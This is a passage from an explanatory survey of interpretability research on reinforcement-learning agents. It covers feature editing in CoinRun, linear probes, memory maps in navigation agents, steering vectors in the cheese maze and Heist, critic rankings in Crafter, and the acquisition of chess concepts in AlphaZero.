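| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the buzzsaw pattern made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and hardly affected other failures. The other edit was a little less precise. It also increased failures from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. These results are much stronger evidence than a heatmap because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then caused it.

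The last row shows that the explanation is incomplete. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the original agent failed 32.20% of levels because of them, so removing the pattern produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that making the buzzsaws invisible did. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% before it began to damage other abilities. The network must therefore have other ways to detect buzzsaws that the researchers didn't find.

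### Whether varied training makes features readable

The researchers found readable features only at the level of objects. This was also the only level at which the game varied, since it rearranged the same objects, with the same few appearances, under the same rules. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorized colour patterns, and later ones contained mixtures that were hard to decipher. The researchers proposed the diversity hypothesis: readable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, the training data vary enough at that level. They reasoned that a network can memorize data with little variety but needs features that work in new situations when the data vary a lot, and that people are more likely to recognize such features.

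To test this, they trained networks on fixed sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, two networks for each size. Two researchers independently judged eight features from each network by whether they picked out the same objects consistently and whether their effect on the value estimate made sense. Averaging over the networks and the judges gives:

| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged readable |
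|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed over 99% of the levels they had trained on, so their training scores did not reflect these differences. The networks trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps remained, using irrelevant background objects as cues.

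The trend is large, but the measurements behind it are rough. Individual ratings for the networks trained on 100 levels ranged from 4% to 53%. The judges could sometimes guess the size of the training set from how smooth the value estimate was, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, performance on unseen levels improved but readability didn't. The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

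The maze network fits poorly with the idea that readable features require varied training. The cheese stayed within one corner of the maze during training, yet the network still has channels that track it. A little variation may be enough, or a filter that responds to yellow may be easy to read however the network learned it. The CoinRun researchers also retrained their network on randomly generated object appearances to try to make the synthesized images readable. This made no noticeable difference, which suggests that variety changes what the network learns only if it matters for the task.

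### How to fit and score a probe

The CoinRun researchers found features first and named them afterwards, whereas a linear probe starts from a quantity whose true value is known. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues, 2019) obtained such values for 22 games from the console's 128 bytes of memory, using annotated source code to work out, for example, which byte stored the ball's horizontal position.

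Anand and colleagues trained a network to turn each frame into 256 numbers, froze it, and fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, for each game variable. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames, used 5,000 more to decide when to stop training, and tested it on another 10,000. They dropped variables that hardly changed and made sure no test frame also appeared in the training set. They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's guesses for a value that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1.

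For Breakout, always guessing the most common value scored 0.17, and a probe on an untrained network with random weights scored 0.51. The best method that learned without labels reached 0.88, and a network trained directly on the labels reached 0.94. Random filters preserve a lot of information about where things are on the screen, and a probe can use it, so a score of 0.5 is not evidence of learning even though it is three times the score for guessing. The networks in this comparison learned from unlabelled frames without any reward, so their scores are weak evidence about what agents learn. Later work still uses the procedure, for example *Unsupervised Representation Learning in Partially Observable Atari Games* (Meng et al., 2023).

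For quantities such as distances, researchers usually fit the probe by ridge regression. It chooses weights $w$ and a constant $b$ to minimize

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - w \cdot h_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the list of activations for frame $i$ and $y_i$ is the true value. The second term penalizes large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents in the training data. A common score on the test frames is

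$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the probe's prediction and $\bar y$ is the average of the true values. A perfect probe scores 1, and always predicting the average scores 0. A score of 0.85 sounds nearly perfect, but the typical error is still $\sqrt{0.15}$, or 39%, of the normal spread of the values. A probe that does worse than the average scores below zero, which usually means that it has fitted noise.

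The probe also has to be compared with one trained on raw pixels, for the same reason as with the cheese's coordinates. Breakout's paddle, for example, moves along a single row of the screen, so a weighted sum of the pixels in that row can already give its position.

### Agents that remember

An agent with a recurrent network, unlike the maze and CoinRun agents, carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. Researchers can therefore study what information this list contains about things the agent can't currently observe.

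In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to cross scanned copies of real houses without sight or touch. At each step, an agent received the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It didn't have to work out its location, but its inputs did not include the locations of walls. After about 2 billion steps of training, agents reached the goal in 95.1% of trips through unfamiliar houses, usually by following walls. When Wijmans and colleagues restricted the agents' memory to the current step, they almost never reached the goal. Performance improved as the agents could use more past steps, up to about 1,000.

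Wijmans and colleagues trained a linear probe to detect from an agent's memory whether the agent's last move had hit something. The probe was 98% accurate, and 96% accurate when it used only ten of the 3,072 numbers in the memory. They compare this with 50% for random guessing, which is an easier baseline to beat than an untrained network.

They did use an untrained network as a baseline when testing for the layout of the house. They trained a separate decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory, covering only areas within 2.5 metres of its path. The score was the overlap between the predicted and true floor space, divided by the total area the two covered. The trained agent's memory scored 32.5%, and the memory of an untrained network guided along the same paths scored 12.5%. The comparison was needed because the decoder was a multilayer network that could learn what houses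 usually look like. When the agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to add a parallel wall to make a corridor. Part of the map therefore comes from the decoder, but the extra 20 points have to come from what the agent learned to store.

Wijmans and colleagues also tested whether the stored information was useful for navigation. They copied the first agent's final memory into a second blind agent, trained to use such memories, and had it repeat the trip. A score of 100% would mean that every trip succeeded by the shortest route. The first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%. A second agent that started with an empty memory scored about 72%, so the copied memory added about 13 percentage points. It helped just as much on the return trip, and the second agent sometimes cut across floor that the first had never crossed. This is good evidence for a spatial representation that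 supports new routes, although the second agent had been trained to read it.

Decoders could recover many of the agent's past positions from its memory, but the memory was incomplete, and the decoders made larger errors on detours that looped back on themselves. This fits the theoretical point that an agent can discard information that no longer affects its reward.

The results were less clear for agents with a depth camera. Maps read from the untrained network's memory scored slightly higher on overlap (42.9% against 40.1%), but maps from the trained agent's memory scored higher on a measure that weighted walls and floor equally (61.8% against 53.1%). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that an agent that can see the walls has easier ways to navigate and less need to store a map. Variety in training also mattered. When they trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it learned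 the shortest routes there but never succeeded in a new house, much like the CoinRun agents that memorized their 100 levels.

Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a larger and more dangerous world called ForageWorld. In this grid of 96 by 96 squares, an agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators while seeing only the 9 by 11 squares around it. The team trained recurrent agents with PPO for 3 billion steps. In each new world, the agents explored in widening loops and then began returning to places where they had found food. They favoured places they had visited recently and places where they had seen more cows.

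Ridge probes on the 512 numbers in the agent's memory could recover its position relative to its starting point as far as 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. The probes were trained on the first 75% of each episode and tested on the rest, so that nearly identical neighbouring steps were not spread across both sets. In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call the result for future positions a strong indicator of planning.

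However, Simmons-Edler and colleagues had trained these agents both to collect reward and to output their current position relative to the start, with a penalty on the squared error. When they removed the position objective, the probes did no better than chance, and the agents did worse in large worlds but not in small ones. Reward alone therefore did not produce a position code that the probes could read, although the paper describes its agents' planning and memory as emergent. The blind agents didn't need a position objective, but they received their position as an input.

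The evidence for planning is also weaker than it first seems. Probes could recover the agent's future position relative to its starting point, but probes for position relative to the agent itself stayed at chance. This would be expected if the memory mainly stored the agent's current position. The agents spent about a quarter of their time asleep and often stayed near food, so their current position was a reasonable guide to where they would be 50 steps later. A fairer baseline would predict the future position from the true current position, and only probes that beat it would suggest that the memory contained information about where the agent was going. In a similar test on the blind agents, decoders predicted position better than chance 10 steps ahead, but not much further.

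### Networks trained to predict

Some agents learn inside a simulator, a separate network trained to predict the next frame from past frames and actions. People call this network a world model because of how it is trained, whatever it represents. One would expect it to represent more of the game than a policy does, since it has to predict everything on the screen, including things that never affect reward.

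Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two of these simulators, IRIS and DIAMOND, on Breakout and Pong. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 symbols and uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the symbols that come next. DIAMOND produces the next frame by gradually removing noise from an image. The best linear probes on Breakout scored as follows, in $R^2$:

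| Source of the probe's input | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Random model | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A probe can read the paddle and the score almost perfectly from the pixels, so only the ball provides evidence that the simulators extracted anything. Even for the ball, the gain may be smaller than it looks. Each probe trained on 8,000 frames, but a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so a pixel probe can easily fit noise. Scores far below zero suggest that it did, and a stronger penalty on its weights might have helped. The random model's scores are also surprisingly low, given how much Anand and colleagues could read from an untrained network.

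In IRIS, most of the information about the ball was present before any prediction. Probes of the part that compresses single frames already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position, and the transformer raised this only to 0.85. Zhang suggests that the transformer handles change over time, which probes for positions in single frames can't properly test. In DIAMOND, linear probes worked best at the narrowest point of the network. In one later layer, a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position scored −0.27 while a small neural network scored 0.91, so the layer held the information in a form that a linear probe couldn't read. Probes of both simulators did better on Pong, scoring at least 0.95 for the ball, probably because its screen is simpler.

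Zhang also pushed IRIS's activations along the directions the probes had found and measured how much its predictions changed. Larger pushes produced larger changes, with correlations of about 0.97, and Zhang concludes that the simulator uses these representations. But a larger push in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measurement also records only the size of the change. To show that IRIS uses the direction for the ball's position, Zhang would need to find that a push along it moves the predicted ball to the corresponding place on the screen.

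## What happens when activations or observations are edited

Editing activations can show that a specific part of a network affects the agent's choices, and sometimes what information that part carries. Editing the observation shows which features of a situation matter to the agent, but not where the network represents them.

One of the most closely studied cases is a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to move a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the top-right five-by-five squares during training. In 2023, Mini and colleagues edited the network's activations to find out what makes the mouse go to the cheese.

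### When the mouse goes to the cheese

The researchers first measured what the network does when the cheese can be anywhere. They ran it on 10,000 random mazes and kept those where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some point, which they call the decision square. They also dropped mazes with the cheese in the training region. In the remaining 5,239 mazes, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often.

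A logistic regression on three distances raised accuracy to 82.4% on mazes it had not been fitted to. The distances were the straight-line distances from the cheese to the corner and to the decision square, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, and accuracy fell to 75.9% without it.

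The straight-line distance to the cheese shouldn't matter to an agent whose only goal is to reach it quickly, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues found that it did have an influence, and they conclude that seeing the cheese nearby triggers the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is fairly weak. The straight-line distance has a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps, and dropping it lowers accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Across 13 networks trained with different cheese regions, its coefficient was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The other two distances had negative coefficients in all 13.

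### Swapping activations between mazes

Mini and colleagues then looked at the 128 channels about halfway through the network and judged by eye that 11 of them track the cheese. In channel 55, for example, a patch of positive activations moves across the 16 by 16 grid as the cheese moves around the maze.

To test whether these channels affect behaviour, the researchers replaced the channels' activations in 200 mazes with activations from other mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

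The 11% suggests that the channels also carry information other than the cheese's position. The 40% did not have to be close to 100%, because two different cheese positions often require the same turn.

A second test gave a less clear result. Mini and colleagues measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes, and compared the 11 channels with 11 others picked at random:

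| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 randomly chosen channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As predicted, the cheese's position mattered only for the cheese-tracking channels. But about 70% of their effect remained when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is smaller than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely right. They suggest they may have picked channels that have large effects in general. An average over all squares can also hide a large change at the few squares where the mouse has a real choice.

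### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

If channel 55 represents where the cheese is, editing it should make the mouse act as if the cheese were somewhere else. Mini and colleagues set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5 and left the other 32,767 unchanged. The mouse often went to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The edit didn't always work, and some parts of the maze were much harder to send the mouse to than others.

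To measure this, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. For a target $t$ steps away along the shortest route, they computed

$$P_{\text{path}} = \left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\right)^{1/t}$$

where $a_i$ is the action that follows the route from square $s_i$. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves, so it doesn't automatically shrink for distant targets. In 13 by 13 mazes it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone. Editing all 11 channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each, raised it to 0.695.

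These figures are probabilities per step, not success rates. With a probability of 0.647 at every step, the mouse would make ten correct moves in a row 1.3% of the time, and with 0.695 it would do so 2.6% of the time. It reaches the target more often than that because it can still arrive after a detour. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, but even there it made the correct moves more likely than in the unedited network.

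Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other circuits for tracking cheese that they didn't find. The CoinRun researchers had the same problem with buzzsaws. The edits may also have worked less well because one large number is a poor imitation of the pattern of activations that real cheese produces in each channel.

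The value of +5.5 is also somewhat artificial, since Mini and colleagues tuned it by hand on one maze to get a strong effect. Such an activation may never occur in normal play, but simple damage to the network is unlikely to explain the result, because a damaged network wouldn't send the mouse to the place the researcher had picked. The experiment shows that the later layers can use channel 55 as a map of where to go, but it is weaker evidence about how much the mouse normally depends on that channel.

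### Subtracting the cheese

Mini and colleagues also made edits that don't require anyone to pick channels. They ran the network twice on the same maze with the mouse at the start, once with the cheese and once without, and took the difference between the two sets of activations. This difference is a steering vector, which researchers add to or subtract from a layer's activations to change behaviour. Let $h(m, c, x)$ be the activations for walls $m$, cheese at $c$ and the mouse at $x$, and let $x_0$ be the starting square. The edited activations are

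$$h' = h(m,c,x) + \alpha\,\big[h(m,c,x_0) - h(m,\varnothing,x_0)\big]$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the maze has no cheese. Across 100 mazes, subtracting the vector ($\alpha = -1$) made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square.

This edit has to work at the starting square, because when $x = x_0$ the formula reduces to $h(m,\varnothing,x_0)$, which is exactly what the layer outputs for a maze without cheese, and the later layers receive no other input. More interestingly, the same fixed vector kept working after the mouse had moved. It also worked in other mazes, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In most of the examples the mouse behaved as if the cheese were hidden, though in a few it didn't.

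Adding the vector ($\alpha = +1$) did not make the mouse pursue the cheese more. This suggests that the vector mostly encodes the cheese's location and doesn't control how strongly the mouse is drawn to it.

A second steering vector came from changing the maze so that a path led further into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse towards the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Adding the corner vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. This is consistent with the network having partly separate mechanisms for the two destinations, but the failed subtraction shows that the corner vector doesn't capture everything that draws the mouse there.

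### What later maze studies add

Follow-up studies of mazes have mostly looked at behaviour and not repeated these edits. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, examined the same network with saliency maps and plots of its channels. They confirmed that the mouse tends to head for the corner. In a maze without cheese, it moved up with a probability of more than 80%. When they put the mouse in the corner, it had less than a 10% chance of moving towards the cheese, which counts against another idea they considered, that the mouse goes to the corner as a step towards reaching the cheese. Each of these results comes from a single hand-made maze.

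In one convolutional layer of the second sequence, Trim and Grayston found no channel that responded only to the cheese. When they grouped the positions in channel 55's layer by their activations, the resulting pictures were hard to interpret. These results don't contradict Mini and colleagues, because the first concerns a different layer and the second uses all 128 channels at once, but they don't independently confirm the 11 channels either.

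Other researchers changed what the agent sees and measured which object it goes to. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 convolutional agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which one it reached first in 100 episodes per pair. To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score and assumed that

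$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It is surprising that their choices were this orderly, because these agents had never had to choose between two objects during training.

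An object's shape usually influenced these agents more than its colour did, but agents in an earlier version of the maze task seemed to rely on colour. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* trained more than 1,000 agents on a simplified version and attributed the colour preference to how the agents had learned to detect the goal object. Convolutional agents therefore don't seem to have a fixed preference for either. None of these experiments shows whether the networks contain anything like channel 55.

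### A game with several goals

The maze has only one object to collect. Researchers later tried similar edits on Heist, another Procgen game, in which the agent must collect blue, green and red keys in that order to open locks and reach a gem. They trained a network with five convolutional layers for about 800 million steps. Even in a maze without locks, where it could go straight to any object, the agent went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

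They found no separate channels for each key. They put each of the four objects in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations as the agent walked towards it. The same channels responded to all four, with similar patterns over time but different strengths. In the last convolutional layer, the average correlation between these patterns was 0.931.

If activation strength helps determine the target, adding the same number to every activation in a layer might change where the agent goes. In the last convolutional layer, adding 4.8 made the agent go to the green key first 94% of the time, and subtracting 5.8 made it go to the red key first 52% of the time. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent it to the red key 75% of the time. The researchers couldn't predict which number would lead to which object, so these edits are more useful for controlling the agent than for explaining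 its behavior. Steering vectors like those from the maze study worked much less well here.

Activations in single channels suggested how the agent keeps track of its targets. In one channel, activations were strongly negative over the parts of the maze that the agent still had to visit. They rose towards zero as it collected the objects, and the channel's average went from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. The researchers predicted that setting a region's activations to zero would make the agent treat that region as finished. When they did this in three arms of a four-armed maze, the agent went to the remaining arm in every test. It still avoided the edited arms when the objects were shuffled, so the edit acted on places rather than particular objects. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to get this result.

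This extends the maze result to a second game, although the encoding is nearly the opposite, with cheese producing positive activations in channel 55 and unfinished areas in Heist producing negative ones. The zeroing test is stronger evidence than the larger edits because zero is within the normal range of activations. When the researchers wrote high values into single channels to attract the agent, most of the values that worked were above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. Zeroing still creates an unusual combination, because it marks an area as finished while the key there is still visible in the image.

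### An agent that steering did not redirect

Not every agent responds to such edits. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes an attempt to redirect a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained by PPO on Craftax, a survival game about gathering resources, making tools and fighting monsters. Linear probes could predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, but probes on the raw observation did just as well. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

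Editing the weights worked better. The experimenter made copies of the agent, trained each one further on a single goal such as hunting cows, and copied the weights that had changed most back into the original. Transferring between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the network, made the original do as well on the new goal as the copy. The experimenter interprets this as evidence that the agent has reflexes tied to specific goals rather than a general planner that can be directed at any goal. But the transferred weights came from extra training on the new goal, so they may have brought the new behaviour with them. The failure with probes also doesn't show that the agent lacks a representation of its goals, since later layers may not use the direction that a probe reads.

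Edits can also affect plans that span many steps. According to *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a network that plays the box-pushing game Sokoban stores a plan of future moves in its activations, and changing the network's weights extended this plan and let the network solve a level it otherwise fails.

### Asking a critic to rank altered situations

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) edited an agent's observations without changing its network. The agent plays Crafter, a simple two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which it collects materials, makes tools and tries to stay alive. It gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, plus 0.1 for each point of health it gains and minus 0.1 for each point it loses.

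The agent is a standard PPO actor and critic with no memory. Its observation is a symbolic list of what is on each visible square, what the agent is carrying, and how much health, food, water and energy it has. Unlike the maze network, the agent never has to recognize a diamond from pixels. The results therefore concern how the critic uses objects it has been given, and are little evidence of how a convolutional network would find them. Naderi and colleagues trained the agent for 100 billion steps with one random seed, and studied the checkpoint at 10 billion.

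They made several versions of the same situation, used the rules of the game to decide which should be worth the most, and checked whether the critic gave that version the highest value. For example, a diamond can only be mined with an iron pickaxe. They took the moment just before the agent mined its first diamond in each of 3,504 episodes, and dropped 21 cases in which it had the materials to make another pickaxe. For each remaining case, they made four versions covering every combination of having or lacking the pickaxe and having or lacking diamonds. To remove the diamonds, they replaced every visible one with stone. The critic passed if it gave the highest value to the version with both the pickaxe and diamonds, which it did in 3,330 of 3,483 cases (95.61%).

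They tested other rules in similar ways. The last column of the table shows what a critic with random values would be expected to score:

| Expected ranking | Cases | Critic agreed | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond with an iron pickaxe is worth most | 3,483 | 95.61% | 25% |
| Iron with a stone pickaxe is worth most | 6,567 | 87.67% | 25% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.31% | 50% |
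| Nearby water adds most when water and health are low | 9,473 | 82.25% | 23% |
| A nearby cow adds most when food and health are low | 9,692 | 83.24% | 23% |
| A late-game inventory lowers the value | 10,000 | 89.06% | 25% |

For the last test, Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories between an early and a late observation from each episode. In both settings, the critic lowered its estimate when the inventory was fuller, even though carrying more is normally useful. The agent has no memory of which achievements it has completed, but a full inventory is a good indication that few rewards are left. This useful shortcut would have been hard to spot from the agent's behaviour alone.

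### What a correct ranking shows

These results are good evidence that the critic's estimate depends on the edited features, because nothing else in the observation changed. It is harder to tell whether the critic has learned the rule, and the answer depends on the ranking the experimenter picked.

Suppose a critic simply added 0.5 for a diamond and 0.2 for an iron pickaxe. It would give the highest value to the version with both and pass the diamond test every time, without representing that one is useless without the other. A stricter test would check that the diamond adds more value when the agent has the pickaxe:

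$$V(\text{both}) - V(\text{pickaxe only}) > V(\text{diamond only}) - V(\text{neither})$$

The inventory result makes the simple explanation less likely, because extra items usually lower this critic's estimate. The tests with water and cows compare differences of this kind, so they're better evidence of a real interaction, even though their scores are lower.

Collecting stone requires a wooden pickaxe, just as iron requires a stone one, but the critic typically gives a lower value to a state with stone and the pickaxe than to one with stone and no pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues attribute this to the inventory shortcut and to how common stone is, and call it a limitation of their method. They may well be right, but the test can't show that the critic hasn't learned a rule if correct rankings count as evidence that it has and wrong ones count as flaws in the test. It would help to decide in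 advance which rankings to test and to report all of them.

Naderi and colleagues conclude that the critic contains a world model. The experiments don't establish this if a world model means information about the effects of actions. A critic could learn that having a diamond and an iron pickaxe together usually comes just before a reward, without representing that mining removes the diamond from the map. The cases also come from moments just before the agent succeeded, so they don't test whether the critic represents a long route to a reward.

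### Why so many episodes ended in lava

Naderi and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes, and 69.0% of them ended with the agent walking into lava. They attribute this to the reward. The agent receives a penalty of 0.1 for each point of health it loses, so starving from full health brings a total penalty of up to 0.9, while stepping into lava ends the episode immediately with no penalty. With the agent's discount of 0.99, even a point of health lost now and regained ten steps later is worth $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10}$, or about −0.01.

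Early in an episode, the achievements still to come easily outweigh these losses, but later there is little left to collect. Even a diamond the agent was certain to reach in 200 steps would have a discounted value of only $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13. This helps explain why lava was also the most common ending in episodes without a diamond (64.2%, compared with 78.0% in episodes with one).

The agent's condition just before it entered the lava fits this explanation. Its food, water or energy was at two or below in 99.2% of cases, although its health was full in 57.2%. The critic's estimate of the return was negative in 71.84% of cases. This figure is hard to interpret because the critic estimates the return under the agent's own policy, and if the agent were certain to step into lava next, the correct estimate would be zero.

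To test the explanation, Naderi and colleagues trained another agent for 10 billion steps with a penalty of 2 for dying, including in lava. This agent stopped dying in lava, and it collected diamonds and ate plants more often. A penalty would also make an agent more careful to avoid accidents, but accidents alone wouldn't explain why the first agent nearly always entered the lava when it was running out of food, water or energy.

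### How the rankings improved during training

The same tests can be run on earlier checkpoints. Naderi and colleagues kept the altered situations fixed and asked the critic from each checkpoint to rank them. The scores for diamonds, iron and plants were noisy at first, then rose as the agent began to complete the matching achievement. The agent learned to collect iron far earlier than the other two, as its success rates show:

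| Training steps | Collects iron | Collects a diamond | Eats a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 100 million | 76.5% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 billion | 93.4% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 billion | 98.3% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
| 100 billion | 100% | 41.7% | 52.8% |

This timing is expected given how the critic learns. Until the agent has mined a diamond, no training target includes the reward for it, so the critic has no way to learn that a diamond and an iron pickaxe are valuable together. The early scores are also hard to interpret because the test situations come from games played by the 10-billion-step agent, and the critic has seen few situations like them early in training. By 10 billion steps, the critic ranked ripe plants correctly 99.31% of the time, but the agent still ate one in only about a fifth of its episodes. The critic can recognize a ripe plant's value long before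 the actor can reliably keep one alive until it ripens.

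## When concepts appear during training

The Crafter critic ranked situations more accurately as its agent learned to complete the matching achievements. However, these rankings only measure the network's output. Researchers find out when a concept appears inside a network by saving checkpoints during training and fitting linear probes to each one.

### Probing a series of checkpoints

The researcher first collects a set of inputs, such as chess positions, and labels each with the value of the concept. The researcher then runs every checkpoint on these inputs, and fits and tests a new probe for each layer of each checkpoint. This produces a grid of scores, with training time along one axis and network depth along the other.

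The inputs have to stay the same across checkpoints because the agent's play changes during training, and that change alone could raise the scores. Each checkpoint needs a new probe because the network's representations drift. A rising score then shows that the concept has become easier to read from the activations. It doesn't show that the network gained information its input lacked, because a layer can only rearrange or discard the information it receives.

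Fixed inputs from skilled play also have a drawback, because early checkpoints have trained on few situations like them. The Crafter tests shared this drawback.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero is model-based. It chooses moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the rules of chess to try out continuations, and a convolutional network guides the search. The network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Training pushes the probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the estimate towards the actual result of the game. McGrath and colleagues probed the network without the search.

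The network has 20 residual blocks. Each outputs 256 channels with one activation per square of the board, for a total of 16,384 activations. The team trained the network for 1 million updates and took their test inputs from 100,000 human games. Some of their concepts, such as king safety and piece mobility, came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. They wrote another 116 themselves, mostly simpler features such as pins, forks and pawn formations.

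To keep the probes from fitting noise in about 100,000 training positions, McGrath and colleagues made them sparse. Sparse probes minimize

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\big(w \cdot z_n + b - c_n\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 + \lambda |b|$$

where $z_n$ is the list of activations for position $n$ and $c_n$ is the true value of the concept. The term $\lVert w \rVert_1$ adds up the absolute sizes of the weights. Unlike the squared penalty in ridge regression, it pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe reads only a small fraction of the activations. For concepts with a range of values, the score was $R^2$. For yes-or-no concepts it was twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing scores 0 and an accuracy of 90% scores 0.8. As controls, the team also fitted probes to the network's raw input and to random numbers in place of a concept.

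Many concepts started to become readable at around 32,000 updates, about 3% of the way through training. The probe for Stockfish's overall score of a position did very badly at first, began to improve substantially after 16,000 updates, and levelled off at 128,000. From 64,000 updates onward, its $R^2$ was above 0.75 in the layers after the tenth block. That is high for such a complicated quantity, though the typical error is still about half the standard deviation of the scores.

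The plots also show where in the network each concept is easiest to read. In trained networks, the score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move kept rising through the layers. This is some evidence that the network represents the effects of actions, since a mate threat depends on what a move would do. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. But the network could also have learned to recognize typical mating patterns, and the probe scores are consistent with both explanations.

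Scores for threats in general, and for the difference in material between the two sides, peaked in an early layer and then dropped sharply. Later layers may discard this information after using it, or encode it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. In either case, a t-SNE map of the last hidden layer, the usual visualization in early studies of Atari agents, might not show it.

A concept can also "appear" in these plots when the network has only made it more compact. A probe could recover how many pieces each side had from the raw input at any point in training, but the difference between the two counts could be recovered only after training, even though computing it takes only a subtraction. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the sparse probes, which can't put weight on every square, and to later layers, which gather the difference into a few activations.

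### What the value estimate depended on first

A concept that a probe can read may have no effect on how the network judges a position. To study this, McGrath and colleagues fitted a model in the other direction, from the true values of the concepts to the network's estimate of who would win:

$$\hat v = \tanh(w \cdot c + b)$$

Here $c$ lists six of Stockfish's concepts, rescaled so that their weights are comparable, and the function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. Fitting this model at each checkpoint shows which concepts best predict the estimate at that time. Material came first, and the subtler concepts followed:

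| Updates | What changed |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material starts to predict the value estimate |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network comes to prefer standard opening moves |
| 32,000 onwards | King safety, threats and mobility start to predict the value estimate |
| 128,000 onwards | The implied values of the pieces are close to the conventional ones |

The dates are approximate because most of the reported training steps are twice the previous one. McGrath and colleagues write elsewhere that mobility gradually entered the estimate between 10,000 and 30,000 updates, the same period as material, so the order of those two is less clear than it looks in the table.

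Independent evidence also supports the order of material and king safety. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, looked at 100 games between each pair of successive checkpoints before he had seen the other results. He thought that the network at 32,000 updates beat the one at 16,000 mainly because it judged material better, and that the network at 64,000 beat the one at 32,000 mainly because it understood king safety better. One plausible reason is that the value estimate learns from the results of the agent's own games. An extra queen helps against almost any opponent, but an exposed king does little harm until the opponent can organize an attack.

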